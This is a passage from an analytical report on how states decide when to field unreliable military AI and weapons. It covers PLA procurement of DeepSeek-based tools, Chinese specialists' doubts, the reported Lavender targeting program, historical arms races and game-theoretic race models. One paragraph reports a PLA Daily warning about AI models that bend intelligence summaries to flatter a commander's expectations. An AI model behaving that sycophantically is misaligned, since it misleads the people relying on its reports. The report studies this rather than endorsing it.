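The PLA can also draw on civilian companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 contract award notices from the same years. Established defence companies still led in these awards, according to *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, a summary by CSET,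 the Georgetown University research centre where the three researchers work.

The short deadlines are better evidence that the PLA tolerates failed projects than that it tolerates failed weapons. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA expects little of each experiment, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. A buyer can try ten cheap prototypes, discard nine and still hold the tenth to a strict standard. Some requests were very demanding, and at least one specified surveillance cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. By the rule given earlier, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million captures without an error.

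The most visible evidence for the premise is the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, which included combat drones designed to fly alongside crewed jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for such aircraft was behind China's, according to three unnamed American officials in a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Two officials also said that China was developing systems that let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input. If they are right, China may be ahead, although the same report says it is unclear which country leads. But a state that develops combat drones faster can field them first without applying a looser standard.

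Another reason for early use is that the PLA, according to Probasco and colleagues, sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Suppose a planning program recommends a bad option 20 per cent of the time. It would reduce mistakes in an army whose staff officers choose badly 30 per cent of the time, but increase them in one whose officers do so 10 per cent of the time. The first army could adopt the program years earlier even if both required software to do better than the people it replaces.

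### Doubts among Chinese specialists

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to it. PLA staff wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts he cites thought the United States was ahead in military AI. They worried that:

- operators could not explain or predict what a neural network would do, and might lose control of it;
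- small changes to an input could deceive it, and an enemy could tamper with its training data;
- unreliable weapons could kill civilians or friendly troops, or start or escalate a war;
- soldiers who distrusted a system would use it badly or not at all.

The last worry resembles the Pentagon's 2022 argument that reliability speeds adoption. The experts also thought China lacked adequate standards for developing and testing intelligent weapons. Some noted that testers cannot try an autonomous weapon in every situation, and that a drone that passes tests alone must be tested again as part of a swarm. At least one explicitly urged caution in using military AI.

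These articles predate current language models, but similar doubts appear in later writing. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) surveyed what PLA researchers wrote about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases some of its models openly. Researchers at an army academy judged the large R1 model too big for small autonomous platforms. The more compact V3 fitted better but reasoned less deeply, and it sometimes gave unstable or dangerous advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. They also complained that the test samples were too small to support firm conclusions.

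In June 2026 the PLA's official newspaper, the PLA Daily, called for action against AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). A commander who expects an enemy to retreat, for example, might get an intelligence summary that agrees with him. Ordinary accuracy tests could miss this fault if testers asked only neutral questions.

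Bresnick cautions that many of the authors have no access to secret programmes, that those who do would not discuss them, and that censorship may remove the harshest criticism. He does not claim that they influence decisions. American experts have voiced similar doubts about military AI while the Pentagon ordered faster deployment. The articles are therefore good evidence that Chinese specialists understand and dislike unpredictability, but weaker evidence of how much of it their leaders will accept.

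### The Party's control over its commanders

The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the armed forces gives it a reason to distrust weapons that act on their own. Xi commands the forces through the Central Military Commission, whose newspaper, the PLA Daily, regularly tells readers that human commanders keep the final decision. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for phrases to this effect and found them in 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Articles about AI increased only 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513, so growing coverage of AI has not displaced the message.

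Lim counted phrases rather than interpreting every article, and he treats the counts as evidence of what the institution has publicly committed to, not of what officers believe. The commitment also leaves room for autonomous weapons. In the PLA Daily's account, a commander may delegate limited autonomy to a machine as long as he can intervene. The American directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is about as flexible.

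A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the New York Times that China had proposed international frameworks for military AI and favoured "a prudent and responsible attitude" towards developing it. In 2024 China and the United States made a non-binding pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither statement sets a standard for testing or specifies what a person must check before approving a conventional attack. According to Bresnick, as of 2024 the PLA had not published official guidance on how it would use AI in intelligentised warfare.

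Political control could make the PLA slower than its rivals to use autonomous weapons. In November 2026, PLA Daily writers argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that American analysts doubted the Party would let officers decide for themselves. Gertz's *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare* quotes an analyst named Arostegui, who thinks that American and allied forces willing to delegate more could have "a decisive speed advantage" over PLA units held up by political oversight and ethical reviews. This reverses the usual premise that China is the less cautious side.

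But a government that distrusts its officers may also welcome software that lets headquarters direct more of the fighting. The PLA has requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In January 2026 the defence ministry put two of the PLA's most experienced commanders, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, under investigation. That left only one of the six men Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim argues that Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he does not trust. If so, the Party's concern for control should delay weapons that choose their own targets more than it delays decision-support systems, whose mistakes affect the fighting only if an officer approves them.

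### Testing without a war

China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and some of the experts Bresnick read feared that it therefore lacked the combat data needed to train intelligent weapons. Exercises produce data, but they are smaller and less intense than real fighting, so a system trained on that data may behave differently in war. Authors from a naval academy added that the PLA still keeps some data on paper and seldom digitises it.

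A force at war gathers evidence of reliability that is hard to reproduce in peacetime. It uses its weapons in very large numbers, against an enemy trying to defeat them, and in weather and terrain that no tester chose. Showing that a drone is 99.9 per cent reliable takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Ukraine flew that many drones every 11 hours on average in 2025. A peacetime force that could arrange 500 realistic flights a year would need six years, and would still have tested the drone only against its own assumptions about the enemy.

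Combat data also has faults. Some Chinese authors pointed out that confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label battlefield events correctly. American forces have fought recently, but mostly against opponents with weaker jamming and air defences than China's, so they too have limited evidence about a war with China.

China can fill part of the gap with other countries' experience. According to a summary by the Syrian news agency SANA, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* notes that Chinese researchers consider the shortage of varied, real-world data an obstacle to drones that recognise what they see, and that lessons from Russian drones in Ukraine could help. The experts in Bresnick's study also suggested simulation, methods that learn from small samples, and help from commercial data firms. However, lessons from Ukraine would help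 little with ships in the Taiwan Strait.

Fear of punishment can distort the data the PLA does collect. According to a summary of Lim's article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he argues that officers under political pressure may exaggerate their units' readiness, and that AI trained on their reports would repeat the exaggeration and make it seem objective. The same could happen in weapons trials. Suppose a drone fails 10 per cent of the time and its crews conceal half of the failures. Its record would show a failure rate of 5 per cent, so it would pass a requirement that allows no more than 5 per cent. The PLA could then field unreliable weapons early without its leaders having decided to accept the unreliability.

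Foreigners have even less evidence. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, relies partly on officers from the United States, Japan, India and other countries who had met Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. Such meetings show how crews handle their ships and aircraft but reveal little about how often a targeting program is wrong.

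### From the parade ground to the unit

China has long displayed drone swarms before it could use them in war. At an air show in Zhuhai in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones together but showed them attacking a missile launcher only in an animated film. More recent systems are at different stages, and few have clearly gone beyond demonstrations and trials.

| System | Furthest stage on public record | What would count as proof of fielding |
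|---|---|---|
| Combat drones that fly with crewed jets | Paraded, September 2025 | A named air unit flies them in routine training without the maker's staff |
| Unmanned ground vehicles and underwater drones | Paraded, September 2025 | Ordinary units maintain and operate them |
| Atlas, an AI-assisted drone swarm, and Jiutian, an aircraft that releases small drones | Shown, 2026 | A unit launches swarms repeatedly in exercises, including under jamming |
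| AI for recognising targets, assigning fire and advising commanders | Tried in exercises, 2026 | Several units use the same tools in their everyday command posts |
| DeepSeek-based tools for text and analysis | Contracts awarded, some pilot projects under way | Units accept the software and use it regularly |
| DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles | Requested by the PLA | Delivery, followed by trials with military operators |

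The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* is the source for the list of paraded ground and underwater vehicles, and SANA's summary of the Commission's report is the source for the 2026 entries. The exercises are the strongest evidence of progress because soldiers took part, but an exercise can include a trial version of a system, as Western observers found with the T-72 tank. The PLA has not used any of these systems in a war.

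Procurement documents are detailed but cover only the first steps in adopting a technology. A request shows what a unit wants, and an award shows that a company has promised to supply it. The company must then deliver a working product, and the unit must accept it and train people to use it. Probasco and colleagues state that the requests they studied do not show whether any proposal led to a working system that the PLA adopted, or how well such systems perform.

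DeepSeek shows how quickly military orders can follow a new model. Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and private companies won most of the contracts. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek's models and only one that named a model from its rival Alibaba. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in Cheung's study, the Taipei Times (2025) reported, and China's defence ministry did not answer the agency's questions. The totals are small for a procurement site that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

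McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes AI systems that some PLA units sought. In August 2025 one unit asked for DeepSeek-based software to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In March a unit in Anhui province had ordered a system for cyber training that would include "intelligent attack". An analyst can correct a poor translation, and an error on a training network harms nobody outside it. These tasks are also easier than choosing targets, so early use of DeepSeek for them is weak evidence of how much failure the PLA would accept in a weapon. If the PLA skipped long trials before fielding the system requested for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, that would be stronger evidence.

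### The gap in frontier models

The United States still appears to lead in frontier models, but the lead may be small. In February 2026 Probasco and colleagues called China "competitive with the United States" in large language models, which does not show how many months apart the two countries are. China's reliance on foreign technology suggests that the United States is ahead. In April McFaul and Bresnick wrote that many of the Chinese models the PLA is buying, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips, and that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories had reportedly trained models on the outputs of American ones. The Commission found in November that China had not yet overcome its dependence on foreign technology for the most advanced processors, memory and chip-making equipment.

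PLA researchers make large claims for DeepSeek. One paper reports that its design uses about 40 per cent less energy in training than GPT-4-class models, with equal accuracy. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is little guide to the present gap between Chinese and American models. The PLA also does not always use China's best models. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested 16 advanced Nvidia chips to run versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen small enough for a modest research project.

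Slow procurement could erase a short American lead in AI development. Suppose each country's armed forces order a system as soon as their own developers have a model with a given ability. If a PLA unit receives its system after six months and an American unit waits 12 months for permission to run one on its network, the PLA unit is first as long as Chinese developers are less than six months behind. With the shortest Chinese delivery deadline of three months and the longest American wait of 18, the PLA unit would be first even if Chinese developers were almost 15 months behind. But if the Pentagon met its 30-day target for granting permission, then even with a three-month Chinese deadline, the PLA would be first only if Chinese developers were more than two months ahead. These differences come from paperwork and contract terms, and the PLA would still have to test the software and train its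 users after delivery.

So far the American armed forces have gone further with language models than the PLA. They used Claude to help generate and rank targets in the war with Iran, while the public evidence on DeepSeek in the PLA consists of research, contracts and pilot projects. China may have secret systems in service, but on the public record the United States, which has the leading models, was also the first country to use one for targeting in a large war.

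## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the main cases, a slower developer seldom fielded a weapon first. Where it did, tolerance of failure was only one possible reason. Question marks in the table indicate uncertain entries.

| Case | Ahead in development | First to field, and lead | Unreliability accepted | Urgency | Cost of a failure | Lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
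| Submarine ballistic missiles, 1950s | Soviet Union in rockets, United States in nuclear propulsion and solid fuel | Soviet Union, about 2 years (?) | 23% of launches at sea failed | High (?) | A lost missile; in war, a failed strike | None; Polaris outclassed it |
| Soviet missile defence, 1960s | Unclear | Soviet Union, lead unknown (?) | Not fully effective | High (?) | An undefended target | Little (?) |
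| Computing in weapons, to 1983 | United States, 5 to 15 years | Soviet Union by 1 year at best, United States by up to 9 (?) | Unknown | Unclear | Varied by weapon | None |
| American missile defence, 2004 | United States (?) | No direct race | 3 misses in 8 tests, 2007 to 2019 | Disputed | Possibly a city | Unclear |
| Predator, 2001 | United States | United States, lead not measured | Poor target location; about 20 aircraft lost | High | Under $3.5 million; more once armed | Some (?) |
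| Hypersonic gliders | Unclear | Russia and China, at least 2 years 9 months (?) | Unknown | Higher in Russia and China (?) | A failed strike; worse if a nuclear missile strays | Too early to tell |
| Uran-9, 2019 | Unclear | Russia, on paper (?) | 19 losses of control in Syria | Low | A robot, and perhaps people near it | None visible |
| Drones with terminal guidance | United States in the basic technique | Ukraine and Russia, lead not measured | 20 to 30% of guided attacks miss (?) | Very high in Ukraine | Usually one cheap drone | Narrow (?) |
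| Language models for targeting, 2026 | United States (?) | United States, on the public record | Unknown | Disputed | Civilian lives | Too early to tell |

Soviet computing, where the lag was shortest, is the clearest example of a slower developer deploying a technology first, but the reliability of the equipment is unknown. Ukraine's guided drones are a weaker example, because the basic technique was already old.

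The failure rates are not comparable because they measure different events, such as a missile failing to launch or an interceptor missing a test target, and because each government counted failures in its own way. But states seem to have accepted frequent failures when they lost little in each one, as with drones, or were no worse off than without the weapon, as with missile defence. Data is scarcest on the most serious failures, in which a weapon kills the wrong people.

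### Five reasons to field early

| Reason | Best example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern for failure | Uran-9 | An official target; prestige |
| Urgency | Ukraine's guided drones | Failures so cheap that the drones would pay in peacetime too |
| An easier task | R-11FM, Avangard | For the Avangard, a looser standard or faster development |
| Little to lose from making existing forces obsolete | The French ironclad *Gloire* | Ordinary differences in building schedules |
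| Organisational capacity | Soviet upgrades of existing weapons | A looser standard, since reliability is unknown |

Low concern for failure could explain why Russia accepted the Uran-9 soon after a bad trial, and why the American missile defence programme kept delivering CE-II kill vehicles after the first one missed. But neither case shows how serious the responsible officials thought a failure would be.

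Urgency explains Ukraine's use of some drones better than others. Guidance modules are so cheap that even an army in no hurry would want them. But if Ukraine does let drones find and attack targets without further approval, only the emergency or placing a low value on the victims could justify it.

One can distinguish an easier task from a looser standard by checking whether a state with stricter standards would have accepted the same limitation. A submarine had to surface before firing the R-11FM, but the same was true of the American Regulus, so the Soviet navy was not unusual in accepting that weakness. The Avangard can't be compared in this way because the United States is not known to be developing a nuclear-armed glider.

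### The ironclads

A state with a strong force has a reason to delay a weapon that would make that force obsolete. In November 1859 France launched *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, a wooden warship covered in iron plates. Britain had the larger fleet of wooden warships, so it had more to lose from a change to armour. It launched the iron-hulled *Warrior* 13 months after *Gloire*. *Gloire* entered service in 1860 and *Warrior* in 1861.

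The earlier model can include this loss. If a new weapon takes L units a year off the value of the old forces, fielding it pays once

q < (b − L)/(mD)

State A expected 10 units of benefit a year from the new weapon and could accept a failure rate of 1 per cent. If fielding the weapon also reduced the value of its old forces by 6 units a year, it could accept only 0.4 per cent, and would field the weapon after 9.7 years instead of 7.8. The lost value of the old forces causes this delay, though an observer might attribute it to a strict attitude to reliability. Once State B has the weapon, State A's old forces lose their value whether or not State A fields its own. Fielding the weapon then causes no further loss, so L falls to zero and State A's limit returns to 1 per cent.

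Britain's quick answer fits this pattern. Its shipyards could evidently build an ironclad, and they began work on *Warrior* in May 1859, after the French had started *Gloire* but before they launched it. However, the two ships entered service so close together that a slightly later decision or a slower yard could explain the gap. The dates are also not evidence that France was willing to accept a ship that worked less predictably.

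### The capacity to adopt

Governments may also be late because their armed forces are bad at absorbing new technology. According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which he applies to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, how a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the unit cost and on whether the technology has commercial uses. An innovation requires more organisational change if it alters what a service sees as its main task or threatens the service's high-status members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

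In the mid-19th century, every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct armies quickly. By contrast, the Soviet Union tried for decades to master aircraft carriers and failed, because launching and recovering aircraft at sea and coordinating them with other ships is very difficult.

Horowitz uses the theory to explain why some American AI projects met less resistance than others. Project Maven sorted drone video without threatening any high-status job or changing how a service fought. The X-47B, a drone that could autonomously take off from and land on a carrier, could have disrupted naval aviation, and the military did not fund its production.

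Under the theory, then, the United States should have fielded decision-support software before autonomous combat aircraft, and it did. Different reliability requirements would produce the same order, since a person can catch the software's mistakes. The two explanations overlap. Horowitz writes that senior officers trust a technology more if it works in predictable and explainable ways, so unpredictability can itself make a weapon hard to adopt.

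The theory is easy to apply too broadly. Horowitz warns that explanations based on an organisation's culture risk being circular, because it is hard to measure openness to a new technology until the organisation has adopted it or tried to. The case of the Soviet design bureaus partly avoids this problem, because American analysts described the bureaus' working methods separately from how quickly the bureaus fielded computers. But the analysts did not measure how much of the time saved came from those methods.

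### Lavender

Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza suggests that a technically advanced democracy may also accept a high error rate in war. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 magazine, describes a program that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks, although it knew that the program made "errors" in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

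At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man marked despite having no link to a militant group.

The 10 per cent figure more plausibly means that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked was marked wrongly, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000, than that Lavender wrongly marked 10 per cent of all non-militants. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100. If it scored a million adults, of whom 30,000 were militants, wrongly marking 10 per cent of the others would mean 97,000 errors, far more than the number of people on the list. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant, and some of those marked reportedly had only loose connections to a militant.

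In a published reply to the Guardian, the IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It did not address the 10 per cent figure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who also describe such tools as a very preliminary step before legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers review the recommendations.

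RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the system, but concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It argues that the army struck so many targets that people are unlikely to have analysed each one thoroughly. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because a large staff could have reviewed many targets and the number of strikes does not show how many began with Lavender.

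According to RUSI, +972 also reported that commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one low-ranking militant. If every strike killed its intended target and 15 civilian bystanders, 100 strikes with perfect identification would kill 100 militants and 1,500 civilians. If ten of the targets were civilians misidentified as militants, the same strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,510 civilians, raising civilian deaths per militant from 15 to about 17. Under these assumptions, the number of bystander deaths that commanders could accept would matter far more than the program's errors. The IDF says it judges the expected harm of each strike individually.

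If the reports about Israel are true, low concern for harm to Palestinian civilians explains its looser standard better than urgency does. The war began with a large attack on Israeli territory, so urgency could explain the standard, but a government in urgent need should still try to learn from its mistakes. RUSI found no indication that the army was using the results of strikes to correct its models, and +972 reported that the army had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. Much of the evidence comes from the same contested reporting.

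### Do autocracies accept more failure?

Autocracies can hide their accidents more easily, and Horowitz adds that autocrats distrust their own people and may like to hand some military decisions to algorithms. But he thinks democracies also have a reason to adopt AI, since it can put fewer of their soldiers at risk. Writing in the Chinese military press suggests that an autocrat may also distrust a machine he can't fully control.

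The best quantitative work concerns drones. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) used the first systematic data on the spread of drones to compare states' interest in drones with their capacity to obtain them. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examined which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Whether a country was a democracy had no significant effect up to 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, a change the paper attributes to China's entry into the export market.

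The lack of a difference before 2011 is evidence against the idea that autocracies are always readier to take up new weapons. If they were, one would expect more of them to have sought armed drones even then, although a shortage of sellers may have discouraged them. A change in supply also explains the later difference without any change in what autocrats were willing to accept.

The study provides little evidence about reliability because it counts the drones that countries sought or obtained, not how often those drones crashed or hit the wrong target. A government might buy a Chinese drone because it accepts more failures, because nobody else will sell it one, or because the drone is good enough. To distinguish between these reasons, researchers would need to know the failure rates of the drones available to each buyer and why the buyer chose the one it did.

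In the drone study, Horowitz and colleagues also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones. Prestige is another reason to field a weapon early, and outsiders could easily mistake it for indifference to failure. A government that wants a weapon mainly for show gets much of the benefit before anyone uses it. Prestige could explain both the Soviet boasts about missile defence and Russia's target for autonomous forces.

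The individual cases do not follow a clear pattern by type of government either. The United States, a democracy, skipped important tests of both the Osprey and its missile interceptors. Because American auditors publish reports of such lapses, a comparison based on known failures could make democracies look more careless than they are.

### How long a lead lasts

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares when states first achieved major strategic technologies. He gives these approximate gaps between the first and second state:

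| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
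| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The average gap is about 26 months, but three of the six gaps are four months or less. Second states often benefited from espionage and public information, and merely knowing that a technology was possible encouraged them to try it.

Some of the gaps depend on which event is counted. The fusion dates of 1952 and 1953 do not fit a gap of 36 months. The Soviet test of November 1955, the country's first of a two-stage hydrogen bomb, fits that figure better than the 1953 test of a more limited device. Bostrom also puts the United States first with intercontinental missiles, although the Soviet SS-6 flew in 1957. He seems to count something later than a first flight.

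These gaps measure achievement, not reliability, because one successful nuclear test or spaceflight is enough to put a state on the list. By the rule for failure-free trials, a single success shows with 95 per cent confidence only that a system works more than 5 per cent of the time.

The gaps are still useful for comparison. In the earlier model, State A needs 4.6 years, or 55 months, to cut its failure rate from 10 to 1 per cent, which is longer than five of Bostrom's six gaps. If real weapons improved at the model's invented pace, a state that accepted a 10 per cent failure rate could deploy before a rival that insisted on 1 per cent, even if the rival had a typical development lead.

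A later starter can also overtake an earlier one without a looser standard. In Bostrom's full table, France tested a fission bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, but China reached the fusion bomb in 1967 and France in 1968. China moved from fission to fusion in three years, while France took eight. The dates alone cannot explain the difference, which might reflect priorities, help from abroad or better engineering.

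Whether a short lead matters depends partly on how fast the technology improves afterward. Bostrom argues that a modest lead could become decisive if AI began to improve itself. In one of his scenarios, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a system that drives most of its own improvement, then three more to reach an intelligence far beyond humanity's. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival's system began to drive most of its own improvement. This advantage depends entirely on progress speeding up that sharply, and it comes from a lead in development, so a state that gained its lead by fielding a less finished system would not have it.

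Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects a much smaller advantage from being first, even with an AI that outperforms people on average. Enemies adapt, as both armies in Ukraine did with jamming and with nets that catch drones, and a newly fielded system is likely to have blind spots that enemies can exploit. He also points out that nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a rival's most important interests, and that winning a battle does not guarantee the desired political result. He draws on past wars and does not estimate how long any particular lead would last. His argument fits the table of cases, where early fielding brought a narrow advantage at most, except perhaps with the Predator.

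### The delays that nobody remembers

Programmes that run late or quietly end seldom attract as much attention as early deployments. In January 2010, a prototype of Russia's Stork armed drone crashed and burned during an attempted take-off. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* cited the crash as further evidence that Russia was decades behind the United States in drones. The Stork is much less famous than the Uran-9, but both belong in any account of whether Russia fields unmanned weapons early.

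Suppose that slower developers with loose standards run 100 programmes. Ten put a weapon into service first, and the other 90 end in delay or cancellation. If historians write about eight of the ten early weapons but only nine of the rest, early fielding will seem to happen in 47 per cent of programmes (8 of 17) instead of 10 per cent.

Studying only weapons that were fielded early can also make slow development and loose standards look linked when they are not. In another hypothetical set of 100 programmes, half have fast developers and half have slow ones. In each half, 25 programmes have strict standards and 25 have loose ones, so speed and strictness are unrelated. Every programme fields its weapon early except the 25 that are both slow and strict. Someone who looked only at the weapons fielded early would find that all the slow developers had loose standards, compared with half of the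 fast ones.

The cases in the table are open to this error because most are well known for a weapon that appeared early or failed publicly. They can show how a state came to field a weapon early, but not how often a looser standard leads to early fielding.

A better study would choose its programmes before anyone knew how they ended:

1. List every programme that a fixed group of states began within certain types of weapon and a certain period, using budgets, contracts and archives.
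2. Follow each one until an ordinary unit can use the weapon, the government cancels it, or the study ends.
3. Record the threats the state faced, the difficulty of the task and the forces the weapon would replace, all as they stood before the decision to field.
4. Measure failures in trials and in service, and have the people who do so work without knowing which state fielded first.
5. Record what the government did after failures and after any emergency had passed.

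Researchers could then estimate how each factor changes the chance of fielding in a given year:

h(t) = h₀(t)·exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which programmes still under way enter service after t years, and h₀(t) is the rate when every factor is zero. Each x is a factor such as urgency or the strictness of the requirement, and its β measures that factor's effect on the rate. If exp(β) for urgency were 1.5, an urgent programme would enter service at 1.5 times the rate of a similar programme that was not urgent. Programmes that never produced a weapon would still count for the years they ran.

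Researchers could estimate a state's reliability requirement from the failure rates it accepted in its other programmes, after allowing for differences in urgency and task. A weapon's failure rate on the day of fielding would be a poor measure of that requirement. Weapons usually improve with time, so one fielded early for any reason will tend to be less reliable.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 50 per cent of autocracies' weapons and 30 per cent of democracies' weapons entered service before passing their tests. Researchers would need about 93 weapons from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need more if weapons from the same country tended to have similar results.

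The data on armed drones from 1994 to 2019 show that researchers can follow many countries over decades. Failure rates are harder to collect, especially from secretive governments. If researchers dropped every programme without known failure rates, they would again be studying mainly open states and famous accidents. They could instead keep those programmes and calculate the results twice, once with the lowest plausible failure rates and once with the highest.

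## How rival states respond to each other's deployment decisions

The calculations so far assume that each state chooses its fielding date independently, but one state's decision can change another's. Suppose that State A, which accepts a failure rate of 1 per cent and so plans to field its weapon after 7.8 years, sees State B field its weapon after 5.4 years. If facing that weapon doubles the benefit State A expects from its own, State A can accept a failure rate of 2 per cent and will field its weapon after 6.4 years, even though its leaders care about failure as much as before.

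States may also suffer from each other's failures, for instance if a malfunctioning weapon starts a war. Several researchers have modelled races in which states are under pressure to hurry, and all of them are harmed if something goes wrong.

### A race that can end in disaster

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe analyse a race between two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). It proceeds in rounds:

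1. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology, and both levels are public.
2. Each state waits or deploys. If it deploys, it can use the most capable version it knows how to build or a less capable one that it understands better.
3. A more capable version is likelier to win the race. At a given level of knowledge, it is also likelier to cause a disaster that harms both states.
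4. If nobody wins and there is no disaster, each state has a fixed chance of gaining a level of knowledge before the next round. A state at the highest level can deploy without risk.

If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures hostility. When e is 0.9, a state considers its rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster.

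Consider a state that is behind and will almost certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability s and causes a disaster with probability d. Winning saves it e, while a disaster costs it 1 − e more than losing would. It should therefore gamble if s·e is greater than d(1 − e), or

e > d/(s + d)

If an attempt has a 4 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins both sides, the lagging state will take the risk when its hostility towards its rival, e, is above about 0.71. It does so even though disaster is 2.5 times as likely as victory.

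### When catching up makes a race safer

The leader's extra knowledge lets it deploy an equally capable version more safely. Suppose that this version wins 13 per cent of the time and causes a disaster 1 per cent of the time. The leader could also use a more capable version, which wins 15 per cent of the time and causes a disaster 10 per cent of the time. If each state has a 1 per cent chance of gaining a level in each round, the model gives these results:

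| Hostility (e) | Laggard's chance of winning per attempt | Does the laggard gamble? | Chance of disaster if one state is behind | Chance of disaster if the states are level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | Yes | 37% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 4% | No | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1% | No | 8% | 8% |

(In the last row, the safer version wins only 10 per cent of the time.)

The laggard gambles only when hostility is high and it is close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it catches up, it can use the safer version, and in this example the chance that the race ends in disaster falls from 37 to 7 per cent. The leader's expected loss also falls slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49, even though it has lost its lead.

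Stafford and his co-authors also find cases in which catching up makes a race more dangerous. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard may start taking risks only once it has caught up. The size of the gap alone therefore does not show whether closing it would make the race safer.

### When safer technology leads to more danger

If a technology becomes safer, people may use it in riskier ways. Researchers call this risk compensation, and it can cancel or outweigh the improvement in safety.

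When hostility is 0.9, the two level states both use the safer version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is 7 per cent. Suppose engineers then improve the most capible version, so that it causes a disaster in 7 per cent of attempts instead of 10 and wins in 18 per cent instead of 15. Both states switch to it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to 27 per cent. To make the race safer than it was originally, the engineers would have to reduce the most capable version's chance of disaster to below about 1.7 per cent per attempt.

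The effect depends on states already holding back. A commenter on *notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that AI developers are holding back much for safety, in which case safety work is simply good. Likewise, in the model, making the most capable versions safer lowers the risk if both states already use them.

In military AI, states hold back more in some uses than in others. Ukraine says that a person still approves each drone strike, partly because the software is immature. If target recognition improved from one wrong attack in 100 to one in 1,000, commanders might let drones search for targets themselves. The drones could then kill more of the wrong people despite the lower error rate, because nobody would be checking the software's choices. To guard against this, developers can state which use their tests support, so that a good result in one role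 is not used to justify approving a riskier one.

### What rivals know about each other

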